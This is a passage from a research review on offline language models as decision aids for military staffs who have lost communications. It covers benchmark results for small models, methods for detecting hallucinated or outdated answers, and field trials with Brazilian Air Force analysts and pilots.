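Omissions were the most common failure for every kind of model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted nearly 32,000 missed requirements by keyword and classed 60% as outright omissions and less than 2% as incorrect or unsupported statements. The second percentage is probably too low because the judge did not have the packets, so an invented fuel figure went uncounted if no requirement covered it.

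In one brief, Claude Opus 5 cited the same paragraph three times. The paragraph named seven partner governments, but the model called them only "willing regional partners". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that "a reader checking citations would pass this brief." With local retrieval, too, an officer who opens the cited passage only to confirm a sentence may not look for what the sentence leaves out.

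An officer with a working link may learn what the model left out from an analyst or a neighbouring unit. Without the link, the officer may have only a plan that compares troop numbers correctly but omits the ridge and the village. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the omission. The officer has to remember, unprompted, that the estimate should cover terrain, and then check whether it does.

Other errors are easier to catch. In the N'Djamena scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed scaring the rebels with a fake warning of a helicopter attack, although it had already noted that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters. Its plan turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams. The plan also banned tank fire on the building beside the hospital but called for snipers to shoot at the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which Li and colleagues thought could set off explosions in the courtyard next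 to the hospital. An experienced officer could find all these errors by comparing the plan with the scenario, without an outside source.

Models also treated doubtful reports as facts. The judge checked the known-facts section of each mission analysis for mistakes the experts had listed, and found them in 44% of the cases where they could have occurred. One scenario included a moderate-confidence assessment of who was behind an attack, and a brief lost points if it treated this as confirmed. An officer without communications can catch this mistake by opening the original report, if the stored copy still includes the confidence level.

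### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason at length before it answers helped a little in WARBENCH. In the five of nine models that have a mode for this, it raised decision quality by an average of 0.02 and compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B, the only small model among the five, improved from 0.19 to 0.20 in decision quality and from 38.5% to 42.4% in compliance.

The reasoning text suggests that the legal gain came from checking whether a target was a protected site before settling on a strike. Models that wrote out their steps were more likely to do this. Li and colleagues suggest that a short instruction to list three legal limits first could be an easy safeguard to add, but they did not test one.

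Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high changed their MA-Bench scores by at most 0.08, with some rising and others falling. More reasoning therefore can't be relied on to fill in missing considerations, and the extra text takes time to generate on a laptop.

### A small model that matched GPT-5

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about small models. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops on-device models for the US military. They started with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model that wrote the explanations in Irons's experiment, and trained it further on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. They stored most of the weights at four bits. In their speed tests, the original gpt-oss-20b produced 23 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a high-end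 MacBook Pro.

They compared their model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest available, on four sets of questions: 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch. AI tools helped produce the other sets, which three Army officers vetted. One sample question is how artillery units can provide counterfire when the enemy is using electronic warfare. The reference answer lists preplanned missions, manual gunnery, redundant communications and passive sensors. A judge model graded each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

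EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 both answered at low, medium and high reasoning settings, for twelve comparisons in all. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference, and on a short test chance can explain a large difference. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on the medic questions and 39% more on the cyber questions, and both results counted as ties.

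The 5,000-question set gives the firmest evidence. On it, EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning and about 5% more at low. The two models performed about equally, but it is hard to tell how accurate either was. FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the questions and absolute scores, citing national security, and publish only each model's error rate relative to GPT-5's. Two models that both got 5% of the questions wrong would look the same as two that both got 40% wrong. US service members and civil servants can ask to audit the tests.

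EdgeRunner AI's announcement, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks While Running Locally*, presents its model as having GPT-5-class capability for DDIL environments. The model can run without a link, but the sample questions contain no situation reports, so they don't test how it handles reports that are missing or outdated because a link failed.

In August 2026 the company and the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced a successor called EdgeRunner-Camo. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports their claim that it cut error rates by up to 37% on six new sets of Army questions. The partners created those sets themselves, and 37% is only the best of the six results.

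### How both results can hold

Size explains part of the difference. EdgeRunner 20B has five times as many weights as Qwen3.5-4B and also had extra military training. But Gemma 4 31B is even larger and got only about half the best score in MA-Bench, so the type of question probably matters more. A model can learn during training how artillery responds to jamming, but it has to work out which road the enemy took this morning from reports that may be missing or wrong.

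Other researchers have found that small models can do well on doctrine. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on US doctrine and defence news. It answered 86.0% of their multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 78.1% for a general model with 30 billion weights and 92.2% for GPT-5. The team used GPT-5 to screen the questions and answer keys, which may have raised GPT-5's score. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules, models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights scored between 0.69 and 0.84 in most categories. A model with 80 billion weights scored in the same range.

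EdgeRunner's tests may also favour its own model. Three of the four sets came from a version of the software that produced the training data. The team changed the instructions and removed duplicates and close matches, but the reference answers may still have a style that EdgeRunner 20B learned to copy.

Running EdgeRunner 20B on MA-Bench would show whether the model, which does well on doctrine, also does well on incomplete reports. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released the packets, requirements and scoring code, so anyone with access to the model could run this test.

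The EdgeRunner results show that four-bit storage does not always ruin a model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its weights in a four-bit format, which may have made it more robust than the models that Li and colleagues compressed. A staff should test the exact compressed version it plans to carry, since results for the full-precision model may not apply.

### Factual errors and confidence

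By late 2026, a unit could run better models locally than the small ones in WARBENCH. The better models included EdgeRunner 20B, Gemma 4 31B and several with 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence about how often they get facts wrong than about how well they know doctrine.

Park and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, which is built on popular misconceptions. Their military model scored 52.3, about the same as Qwen3-8B (53.2), a general model from the same family. GPT-5 scored 81.7, and four open models with 8 billion weights from other developers scored between 55.0 and 66.6. FitzGerald and colleagues also found no significant change on this test after training their model on military material. Learning doctrine evidently didn't make either model better at resisting false beliefs in general. TruthfulQA has little to do with fuel stocks or enemy positions, so a staff can't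 use the scores as an error rate for its own estimates.

Li, FitzGerald, Park, Lafuente-Mercado and their colleagues scored models' answers but not their calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A staff needs to know how well calibrated a model is because people act on stated confidence. Warren's participants followed the AI more often when it displayed a high confidence percentage. Compression could also affect calibration, because a model could keep most of its accuracy and still become overconfident or underconfident.

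### What model judges can establish

Models judged the answers in the WARBENCH, EdgeRunner 20B and MA-Bench tests. Li and colleagues compared their model judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. With a checklist, the judges reached the same legal verdict as the experts 88.9% of the time on average. Without one, they agreed 71.1% of the time and were about three times as likely to condemn a lawful plan.

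That comparison covered only legal verdicts. The decision-quality scores, including the results for precision and missing reports, were not checked in this way, and the experts behind the checklists specialised in military law rather than tactics. All three judge models were also being tested and scored their own plans. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues looked for bias towards a judge's own output in MA-Bench and found that it raised scores by no more than 0.03. If the bias was similar in WARBENCH, it might affect the order of the top models but couldn't explain a gap between 0.84 and 0.22.

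Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. Four qualified planners graded 190 items, and the judge's grade matched the majority grade on 78% of the items that had one. The planners often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between two planners averaged 0.43, and agreement between the judge and a planner averaged 0.40.

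The judge was less reliable on the listed mistakes. On the 22 items about the most serious mistakes, the planners found the mistake in 9% of cases and the judge in 45%. The team blames confusing wording, because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. The team corrected thirteen such items before the main run, but the judge may still have found too many mistakes. The 44% figure for errors in the known facts is therefore much less reliable than the figures for omissions.

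A judge with a good checklist can determine fairly reliably whether a plan mentions the hospital, but not whether the plan would have reopened the road. The scores also don't show whether a model did better or worse than a captain would have with the same documents, because neither WARBENCH nor MA-Bench includes any plans or briefs written by people. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team would need a week or more to write one brief.

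## Tests of automatic checks that run without a network

The judge model in MA-Bench worked from requirements that experts had written in advance. Nobody writes such requirements for a fuel estimate in the field, so software there has to look for errors using only the model, its answer and the stored files. It can ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, have a second model judge the answer, or compare each sentence with a stored passage.

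### Asking the same question again

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so its answer can change when someone repeats the question. Answers tend to stay the same when they have a firm basis in the model's training or files, and to vary when they are guesses. Agreement sampling measures this variation. The software asks the question several more times, for example five, and checks how well the answers match.

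The simplest measure counts the words that repeated answers share. A common method called SelfCheckGPT instead uses an inference model, a small program trained to detect whether one text implies or contradicts another. The method calculates the fraction of repeated answers that contradict the first one.

Counting words goes wrong when two answers mean the same thing, such as "two days" and "48 hours". Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning:

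1. The model answers the question several times.
2. An inference model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software works out each group's share of the answers, p. In the version that *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes, answers that the model considered more probable count for more.
4. The software computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, adding up over all the groups.

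Suppose a model gives five estimates of how long a brigade's fuel will last: "two days", "48 hours", "about two days", "three days" and "one day". The first three form one group, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H is about 0.95. With five answers, H can range from 0, when they all agree, to ln 5, or about 1.61, when they all differ. Someone still has to decide how high H must be before the software warns the officer.

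A full estimate contains dozens of claims, and any two drafts will differ somewhere. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, and the software counts how many answers support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

Each repeat takes about as long as the original answer. At 23 tokens a second, the speed gpt-oss-20b reached on a MacBook Air, a 300-token paragraph takes 13 seconds and five repeats add about 65 seconds. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) roughly estimates that checks with five samples take 20 seconds or more per passage.

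### Reading token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Software can save these probabilities and average them over the answer. If the answer is "two days" and "two" had a probability of 0.95, all other figures combined had at most 0.05. The officer should recheck the estimate if "two" had only 0.40 and "three" had 0.35.

This check adds almost no computing time because the model computes the probabilities anyway. However, it can't separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. If the model was equally likely to write "48 hours" or "two days", the check will rate "two days" as uncertain, even though both mean the same thing.

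Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared these checks on two models with 3 billion weights, stored at four bits. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without any documents. The table gives each check's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

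| Check | Extra work per answer | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Shared words | Five more answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Five more answers, plus an inference model | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers, plus an inference model | 0.69 | 0.89 |

These scores are very uncertain because only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's counted as correct. The 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.50, which is useless, to 0.86, which is good. Mittal and Mittal emphasise that the ranking of the checks reversed between the two models, but chance could easily explain the reversal.

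The automatic marking may also have rejected correct answers, since models of this size usually get far more than 6% of such questions right. In a second test, on TruthfulQA, Mittal and Mittal found that the marking had accepted many wrong answers, and every check scored close to chance. A unit that wants to know how well a check works on its own model should have people mark the answers. There is no good evidence yet that the slow checks do better than token probabilities on models this small.

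### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement sampling can expose a wrong answer only if the model's answer changes between samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect of this limitation. They put science and trivia questions to four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and sampled 15 extra answers to each question. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 15 matched the model's original wrong answer in meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question sets.

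| Check | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy almost has to fail on repeated errors, because 15 matching answers form a single group with an entropy of zero. The other two checks also got much worse, which is more informative because neither depends on repeated answers.

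Larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many or slightly more that repeated. If a unit upgrades to a larger model, agreement sampling will probably catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

Tan and colleagues had more success with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. On repeated errors in a subject absent from its training data, the probe scored between 0.69 and 0.79. Adding a second model's internal activity raised the range to between 0.79 and 0.88, but the second model had at least 14 billion weights. In a separate comparison, a second model with 3 billion weights raised the score only from 0.825 to 0.845.

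### A second model as judge

The software can ask a second model whether the answer is right instead of reading that model's internal activity. The second model reads the material and writes a short verdict, which usually takes less time than generating five new answers. However, both models have to fit in memory, or the machine has to load them in turn.

Small judge models are not very consistent. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter judge, quantized to four bits, on an Apple computer. In English, it was right 81.5% of the time, but it was consistent in only 63% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the texts. They used only ten original texts per language and added errors to them artificially, so real errors could be harder or easier to spot.

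A judge also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

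Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. The two figures measure different things, because Tan's includes questions that the second model got right, while Kim's covers only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore catch many errors, but when it is also wrong, it will often give the same wrong answer.

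Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much correlated errors reduce the evidence from a vote. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each, and had them pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. For n judges, the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information, which was about 3.5 for these ten. Even if all ten agree, a staff shouldn't treat the result as ten separate opinions.

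On one set of 400 pairs, the five models were right 66% of the time on average with the same prompt, and their majority vote was right 70.5% of the time, a small gain for running five models. Errors were more strongly correlated among three leading commercial models, at 0.56, but the correlation between the errors of commercial and small models was only 0.07. The most independent check on a small model may therefore come from a large commercial one, which a disconnected unit can't reach.

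The software also has to act on the judge's verdict. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers to logic problems, then gave the models the same answers while they solved the problems. Models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. They were also more easily swayed by wrong answers they were already likely to give. Showing the officer the judge's objection is therefore safer than relying on the first model to correct itself.

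### A judge on battlefield hardware

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) present PA-LLM-RAG, a system they designed that uses a judge to control drones and ground robots. They tested it in a simulation of a checkpoint with four gates.

When an order comes in, the system finds the three most relevant rules and adds the latest positions and battery levels. A model turns all this into commands for the machines, and the judge checks the commands against the rules. After the machines move, the judge checks whether the commands had the intended result. One test order was to send every machine to the east gate at once, which broke a rule that each gate must keep at least one machine.

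The team ran four models, quantized to four bits, on a desktop computer without using a graphics processor. Each model got the same ten orders. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded on all ten and averaged 4.17 seconds from order to completion. Qwen-2.5-7B was the slowest, at 6.79 seconds, and failed every order involving an unknown vehicle or a forbidden action. The times include the judge's processing time when the system used it.

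Ten orders are too few to establish reliability. A system that succeeds 74% of the time would still succeed on all ten in about one test in twenty. Solanki and colleagues call the judge independent, but it was the same model with a different prompt, and one of the two success measures was the judge's own verdict. They didn't run the system without the judge, so the results don't show how much it helped. A few lines of ordinary code could check whether every gate still has a machine, but whether a fuel estimate is sound is much less clear-cut.

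### Comparing each sentence with stored text

Support-checking checks an answer against the documents on the unit's machine. The software splits the answer into separate claims, searches the documents for passages on each one, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support it. This can catch an invented figure even if the model that wrote the answer repeats it every time.

A very small model can be trained to check claims without a network. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with 1 billion four-bit weights, which take up about half a gigabyte. It writes a short line of reasoning and then a verdict. Training raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, from 55.7% to 78.1%. Guessing would score 50%. A version trained to give only verdicts scored 57.5%, so most of the gain depended on training the model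 to reason first.

In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights scored about 50 out of 100 on several sets of claims, while the version with 405 billion scored between 75 and 83.

ThinknCheck correctly judged only 52.2% of claims that depended on arithmetic, and a version with extra training in science and arithmetic reached 61.0%. Logistics estimates are largely arithmetic, so a staff should check the calculations with a calculator or a spreadsheet.

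Support-checking can be slow. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports 34 to 38 seconds per item for long claims and documents. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights took 79 seconds per claim on a consumer graphics card. That system searched for evidence online, and searching a local disk would take a different amount of time.

HemingwAI is software that applies the same idea to military documents. In *HemingwAI*, Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe it as suitable for air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. Both work for its developer, the defence contractor ASRC Federal. The software labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and links it to the page it came from. In a live demonstration, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the error and pointed to the paragraph with the correct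 term, Priority Intelligence Requirements.

ASRC Federal carried out all the tests. On random samples of 100 from a public set of about 15,000 questions and answers, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% better at judging whether answers contained errors than Llama 3.2 was when asked directly. Adams and Banerjee don't say whether Llama 3.2 also saw the reference passages. If it didn't, much of the improvement may have come from having the passages. The company's own military experts also tried the system on Army doctrine and judged its output favourably. The software ran on a cloud server with an NVIDIA graphics processor, so the tests don't show how fast it would be on a laptop. At ClaimCheck's speed, an answer with 22 claims would take 29 minutes to check.

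In one example, HemingwAI verified 18 of 22 claims and gave a confidence score of 81.8%, the share of claims verified. The score is not the probability that the answer is right, and omissions don't lower it. A small model also rates each answer for completeness, but Adams and Banerjee report no separate test of those ratings.

### How an outdated figure passes

Suppose Tuesday's return on the unit's server lists a brigade's fuel as 60,000 litres. The brigade burns 40,000 litres on Wednesday, and the link fails before a new return arrives. On Thursday, an officer asks the model how much fuel is left.

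The brigade has only 20,000 litres, but the model finds Tuesday's return and answers 60,000 litres. This wrong answer passes every check. The model gives the same figure five more times, so the entropy is zero. The token probabilities are high because the number is in the passage. A second model reads the same file and gives the same answer. Support-checking finds the sentence in the return and marks the claim as supported.

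Models do the same with outdated facts from their training. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give the example of Llama-2-7B, which named Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Shapiro held the office. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion weights on facts that may have changed since training. Semantic entropy detected which facts had changed with an average AUROC of 0.54, and token probability with 0.52. No other check based on correctness or uncertainty averaged more than 0.56.

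Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe specifically to detect outdated facts, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93. It worked less well for facts that rarely appeared with dates in the training data. A brigade's fuel stock doesn't appear in that data at all, so such a probe probably wouldn't help with it.

A much simpler method may be more useful to a staff. Elbadry and colleagues estimated the chance that a fact had changed as 1 − e^(−ρt), where ρ is how often it usually changes and t is the time since the model's training data ended. This calculation doesn't examine the model, but it scored 0.71 on facts with a history of changes. When the team could look up only a fifth of the answers, this method found 49% of the outdated ones, compared with 63% for the probe.

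The same formula can use a file's age to estimate the chance that it is out of date. If a fuel figure changes about once a day, a two-day-old return has an 86% chance of being out of date. For a two-day-old list of usable bridges that changes once a month, the chance is about 6%. Heavy fighting would make both change faster, so the staff would have to adjust the rates.

### Passing doubtful answers upward

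A cascade uses these checks to decide when to pass a question on. A small model answers first, a larger model takes over if that answer looks doubtful, and a person decides if doubt remains. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested this with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on school science and medical exam questions. To estimate confidence, they asked a model whether the answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They adjusted these estimates using 100 questions with known answers.

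The cascade gave no clear gain in accuracy for the computing it used when the small model checked its own answers. When the larger model did the checking, the best method gained 118% more accuracy per unit of computing on easy science questions than switching to the larger model outright, and 38% more on hard ones. There was no clear gain on the medical questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from a cascade between two kinds of judge, because the judges tended to make mistakes in the same places.

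A unit could carry both Llama models, which together need about 4.5 gigabytes at four-bit precision. Without a link, it couldn't reach any larger model in a data centre or the analysts at higher headquarters. Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that a person is always available and gives the right answer, and their system uses those answers to adjust its thresholds. A disconnected cascade can't use analysts' answers to update its thresholds, and the old ones may not suit the new situation.

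The settings also depend on the penalty assigned to asking a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar set the penalty for referring a question at a tenth of the penalty for an error. If computing costs are ignored, the best policy is then to refer any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a unit raised the referral penalty to half the error penalty because its experts were hard to reach, the system would let through answers with up to a 50% chance of being wrong when nobody else could catch the errors. The unit could instead keep the 10% threshold and have the software mark these answers as unresolved.

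An officer at headquarters can then review the unresolved answers, or send the most important one as a short question when a low-bandwidth link opens. The outdated fuel figure wouldn't be among these answers unless the software also checked the file's age.

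## Trials and fielding with military users

The Brazilian Air Force has tried two offline assistants with its own specialists. Both used models small enough to run on a laptop. In a September 2026 pilot, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave the same exam to four image analysts and three language models. In the other trial, three fighter pilots rated models' answers to questions about air combat tactics. The participants in both trials were service members and the questions were close to their own work, but neither trial involved a link that failed partway through or reports that changed hourly.

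### Four analysts and a manual

Image analysts identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by comparing them with descriptions in a technical manual. In an exam, two officers and two enlisted analysts, all with at least four years' experience, used only the manual to answer ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of electromagnetic waves and antennas. Three got every question right and the fourth got eight. They took 26.5 minutes on average.

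For each question, the offline assistant searched its stored documents and gave a model up to five passages. It ran on a computer with a laptop graphics card. The assistant scored eight in 7.1 minutes with Qwen 2.5, a model with 14 billion weights, and a prompt that asked only for the letter of the right answer.

Dantas and colleagues write in their summary that the assistant matched the human score, but it matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores. Together the analysts missed 2 of 40 answers, while the assistant missed 2 of 10. Ten questions are also too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely, since a model that gets eight right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97% on questions of this kind.

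Spending longer with the manual may have helped the analysts. The one who scored eight finished first, in 15 minutes, while a colleague who reported the same moderate familiarity with the manual took 42 minutes and got everything right. With only two people, this could easily be coincidence. The analysts did better on average than the model, so a unit that has lost communications and distrusts its model can still use the manual as a good way to look up doctrine if it can spare half an hour.

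The analysts did not use the assistant themselves. In the next phase, they will use it to write a reconnaissance report, a task whose mental demand they rated 6 out of 7 when they did it by hand. The plan includes questionnaires on workload, usability, trust and willingness to adopt the tool, but it lists no score for the correctness of the finished report. Without one, the researchers may not be able to tell whether the analysts' trust in the assistant is justified.

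### What a written justification costs

Dantas and colleagues also ran the exam with a prompt that required two to four lines of justification for each answer, which they consider essential for auditing. The table gives each model's correct answers out of ten and its average time per question.

| Model | Answer only | With a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) | 8 correct, 43 seconds | 8 correct, 122 seconds |
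| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion weights) | 8 correct, 142 seconds | 8 correct, 228 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 7 correct, 3 seconds | 5 correct, 44 seconds |

Justifications nearly tripled Qwen's time on the whole exam, to 20.3 minutes, which is longer than the fastest analyst needed. If a logistics estimate contained 20 claims and each took an extra 79 seconds to justify, the justifications would add 26 minutes.

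Much of the delay comes from the hardware. The two larger models don't fit in the graphics card's 8 gigabytes of memory, so the computer has to keep moving parts of them between its main memory and the card, and every extra word adds to the wait. Llama does fit, which makes its 41 extra seconds harder to explain. A MacBook Air in the speed tests by FitzGerald and colleagues could have generated more than 900 tokens in that time, far more than four lines. Llama may have written much more than the prompt asked for, or something else may have slowed the machine.

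Llama's score also fell from seven to five. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a small model can make an early mistake in its justification and then choose the option that fits the mistake. This is plausible because a model generates each word based on the words before it, but the trial can't confirm it. The drop is only two questions, and if exactly two answers changed, chance alone would move both in the same direction half the time.

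The team also ran the two prompts at different temperatures, 0.3 with justifications and 0 without. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Llama's two-point loss could therefore be due to randomness. Repeating both prompts several times at the same temperature would show which explanation is right.

In other studies, small models have done better when they wrote out their reasoning first. This made Rao and colleagues' claim-checker far more accurate and slightly raised Qwen3.5-4B's scores in WARBENCH. But Rao's team had trained their model to reason, and Qwen3.5-4B has a built-in reasoning mode, while Llama 3.1 was only told to justify its answers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before every answer whatever the prompt, scored eight both times. A staff can't count on an ordinary small model to answer better just because it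 is asked to explain.

An officer may want a justification to check anyway. Displaying the passages that the assistant has already found would be quicker, and Si's and Irons's experiments suggest that it is also safer when the model is wrong. The officer could then ask for a justification only when a decision depends on the answer. But a justification produced after the model has answered will probably argue only for that answer, so the officer should read it as one-sided.

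### Fluent answers from missing passages

In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) tested MATE, an assistant for pilot training and tactical decisions. Three Brazilian fighter pilots, who averaged 933 flight hours, rated answers from models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered five questions about one chapter of a tactics book. Their average ratings were between 4.00 and 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 5.

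The three pilots gave the assistant average scores of 5.00 for speed compared with searching the book, 4.33 for clarity, but only 3.67 for using the right content from the chapter. The gap between the last two scores comes from a total difference of two points across the three raters, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Every pilot gave every model a score of 3 on the question about the weaknesses of Fighting Wing, a formation in which one fighter follows and supports a leader. The models differed, but they all received the same passages, so Dantas suspects that the passages were at fault.

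A limit in the software could have caused this. MATE cuts the chapter into segments of 1,200 characters and finds the five that best match the question. It then joins them in order of similarity, but passes on only the first 4,000 characters, which is enough for three segments and a third of the fourth. If the chapter described a weakness of Fighting Wing in the fifth segment, no model would have received it. Running the question again without the limit would show whether the limit was the cause.

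When a model receives only some of the relevant segments, nothing shows it that others are missing. MATE's prompt also told the model to rely strictly on the chapter, so it would write a clear answer from the three and a third segments it had. An officer might similarly ask which bridges on a route can't carry tanks. If five passages each named one weak bridge, the model might list only three. All three would be correct and would pass support-checking. The officer wouldn't know about the other two without opening the full document or already knowing the road.

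The pilots could notice a thin answer because they knew the subject. But their ratings don't measure correctness, because the pilots judged how adequate each answer was without checking it against an answer key. The book is also public, so the models may have learned some of its content in training.

MATE's prompt also told the models to say when a question fell outside the chapter, but the trial didn't test whether they would, because all five questions came from the chapter. A staff that has lost communications needs this behaviour most when it asks about events after its last update.

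### How stored documents age

A manual stored on the unit's computer can replace some of what the unit loses when communications fail. An analyst who isn't sure whether a photograph shows an early-warning radar can no longer call a specialist, but the manual describes the antenna, and the assistant can find the page. The manual is an outside check on the model because the model had no part in writing it.

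How long the check stays valid depends on the subject. The exam covered antenna physics, which doesn't change, but the same manual, published in 2020, also describes equipment. If an entry needs changing about once every ten years, the formula that Elbadry and colleagues used gives a 45% chance that it is out of date in a six-year-old manual. A pilot can still learn from MATE's 1985 tactics book why two fighters should support each other, but the book doesn't cover missiles that an opponent has bought since. The analyst can't learn from any manual, however recent, whether the radar in the photograph has moved.

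The analysts' assistant stores each passage with its document title, page number and type, so an analyst can find the page, but it doesn't store the date of the information. It also saves search results for an hour and discards them when someone uploads a new version of a manual. The software can only search what has reached the machine, so a unit that lost its link in March will keep getting March's guidance, although Dantas and colleagues write that discarding the saved results means analysts always get the latest authorised guidance.

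Users' corrections can also become outdated. When a user marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, the assistant turns the comment into a rule for later answers, and it can hold up to 15 rules. In testing, a reviewer asked for numbered lists, which did no harm. But if an officer wrote that the northern bridge was closed, the assistant could keep routing convoys around it after engineers had reopened it, and a colleague reading the cited manual wouldn't find the reason for the detour.

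The model goes out of date more slowly than the files. According to a product brief published by Intel, EdgeRunner AI updates its application, including the models, every quarter, so a unit cut off for a month would miss at most one update.

### What developers have measured in the field

Developers and armed forces have published more about the speed and availability of offline systems than about their accuracy. EdgeRunner-Camo is a partial exception, because its developer and the US Army compared error rates on Army questions. A data engineer at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center had earlier explained in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that the Army wanted a model trained for its own use because it would be better at Army acronyms and at recommendations based on doctrine. His team only hosted models that outside companies had trained.

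According to Intelligence Community News, the partners trained the new model partly on data from CamoGPT, the center's existing chatbot, and will add it to EdgeRunner AI's platform and other systems. The announcement includes no results on how the model handles missing or outdated reports.

Legion Intelligence has aimed more directly at staff work. In May 2026 it launched Centurion III, a laptop-sized system for units with poor or no network connections, and packages of software agents for particular jobs. Intelligence Community News' *Legion Intelligence unveils Mission Packs* (2026) lists preparing intelligence products and coordinating operations among those jobs. According to ExecutiveBiz (2026), the system is meant to let work continue uninterrupted when the network is lost.

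Carahsoft's *Legion Intelligence at the Edge* reports that a fully disconnected Centurion cut the time to produce intelligence from hours to minutes in the Scarlet Dragon 26-01 exercise. Carahsoft promotes Legion's products, and its summary gives no error rate. Faster drafting could free hours for checking. But if staff use that time to write ten times as many reports, and each still takes as long to check by hand, most will go out unchecked.

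Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, found that data often had to travel thousands of miles to reach troops. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) describes how he and Amazon's cloud business planned small computing centres for single battalions, to replace larger ones that served whole divisions. The planners first assumed that links would work until a conflict began and that most of the AI would run in the cloud. Over the following months, they concluded that smaller models could do more of the work near the troops. The article reports no test of whether those models gave correct answers.

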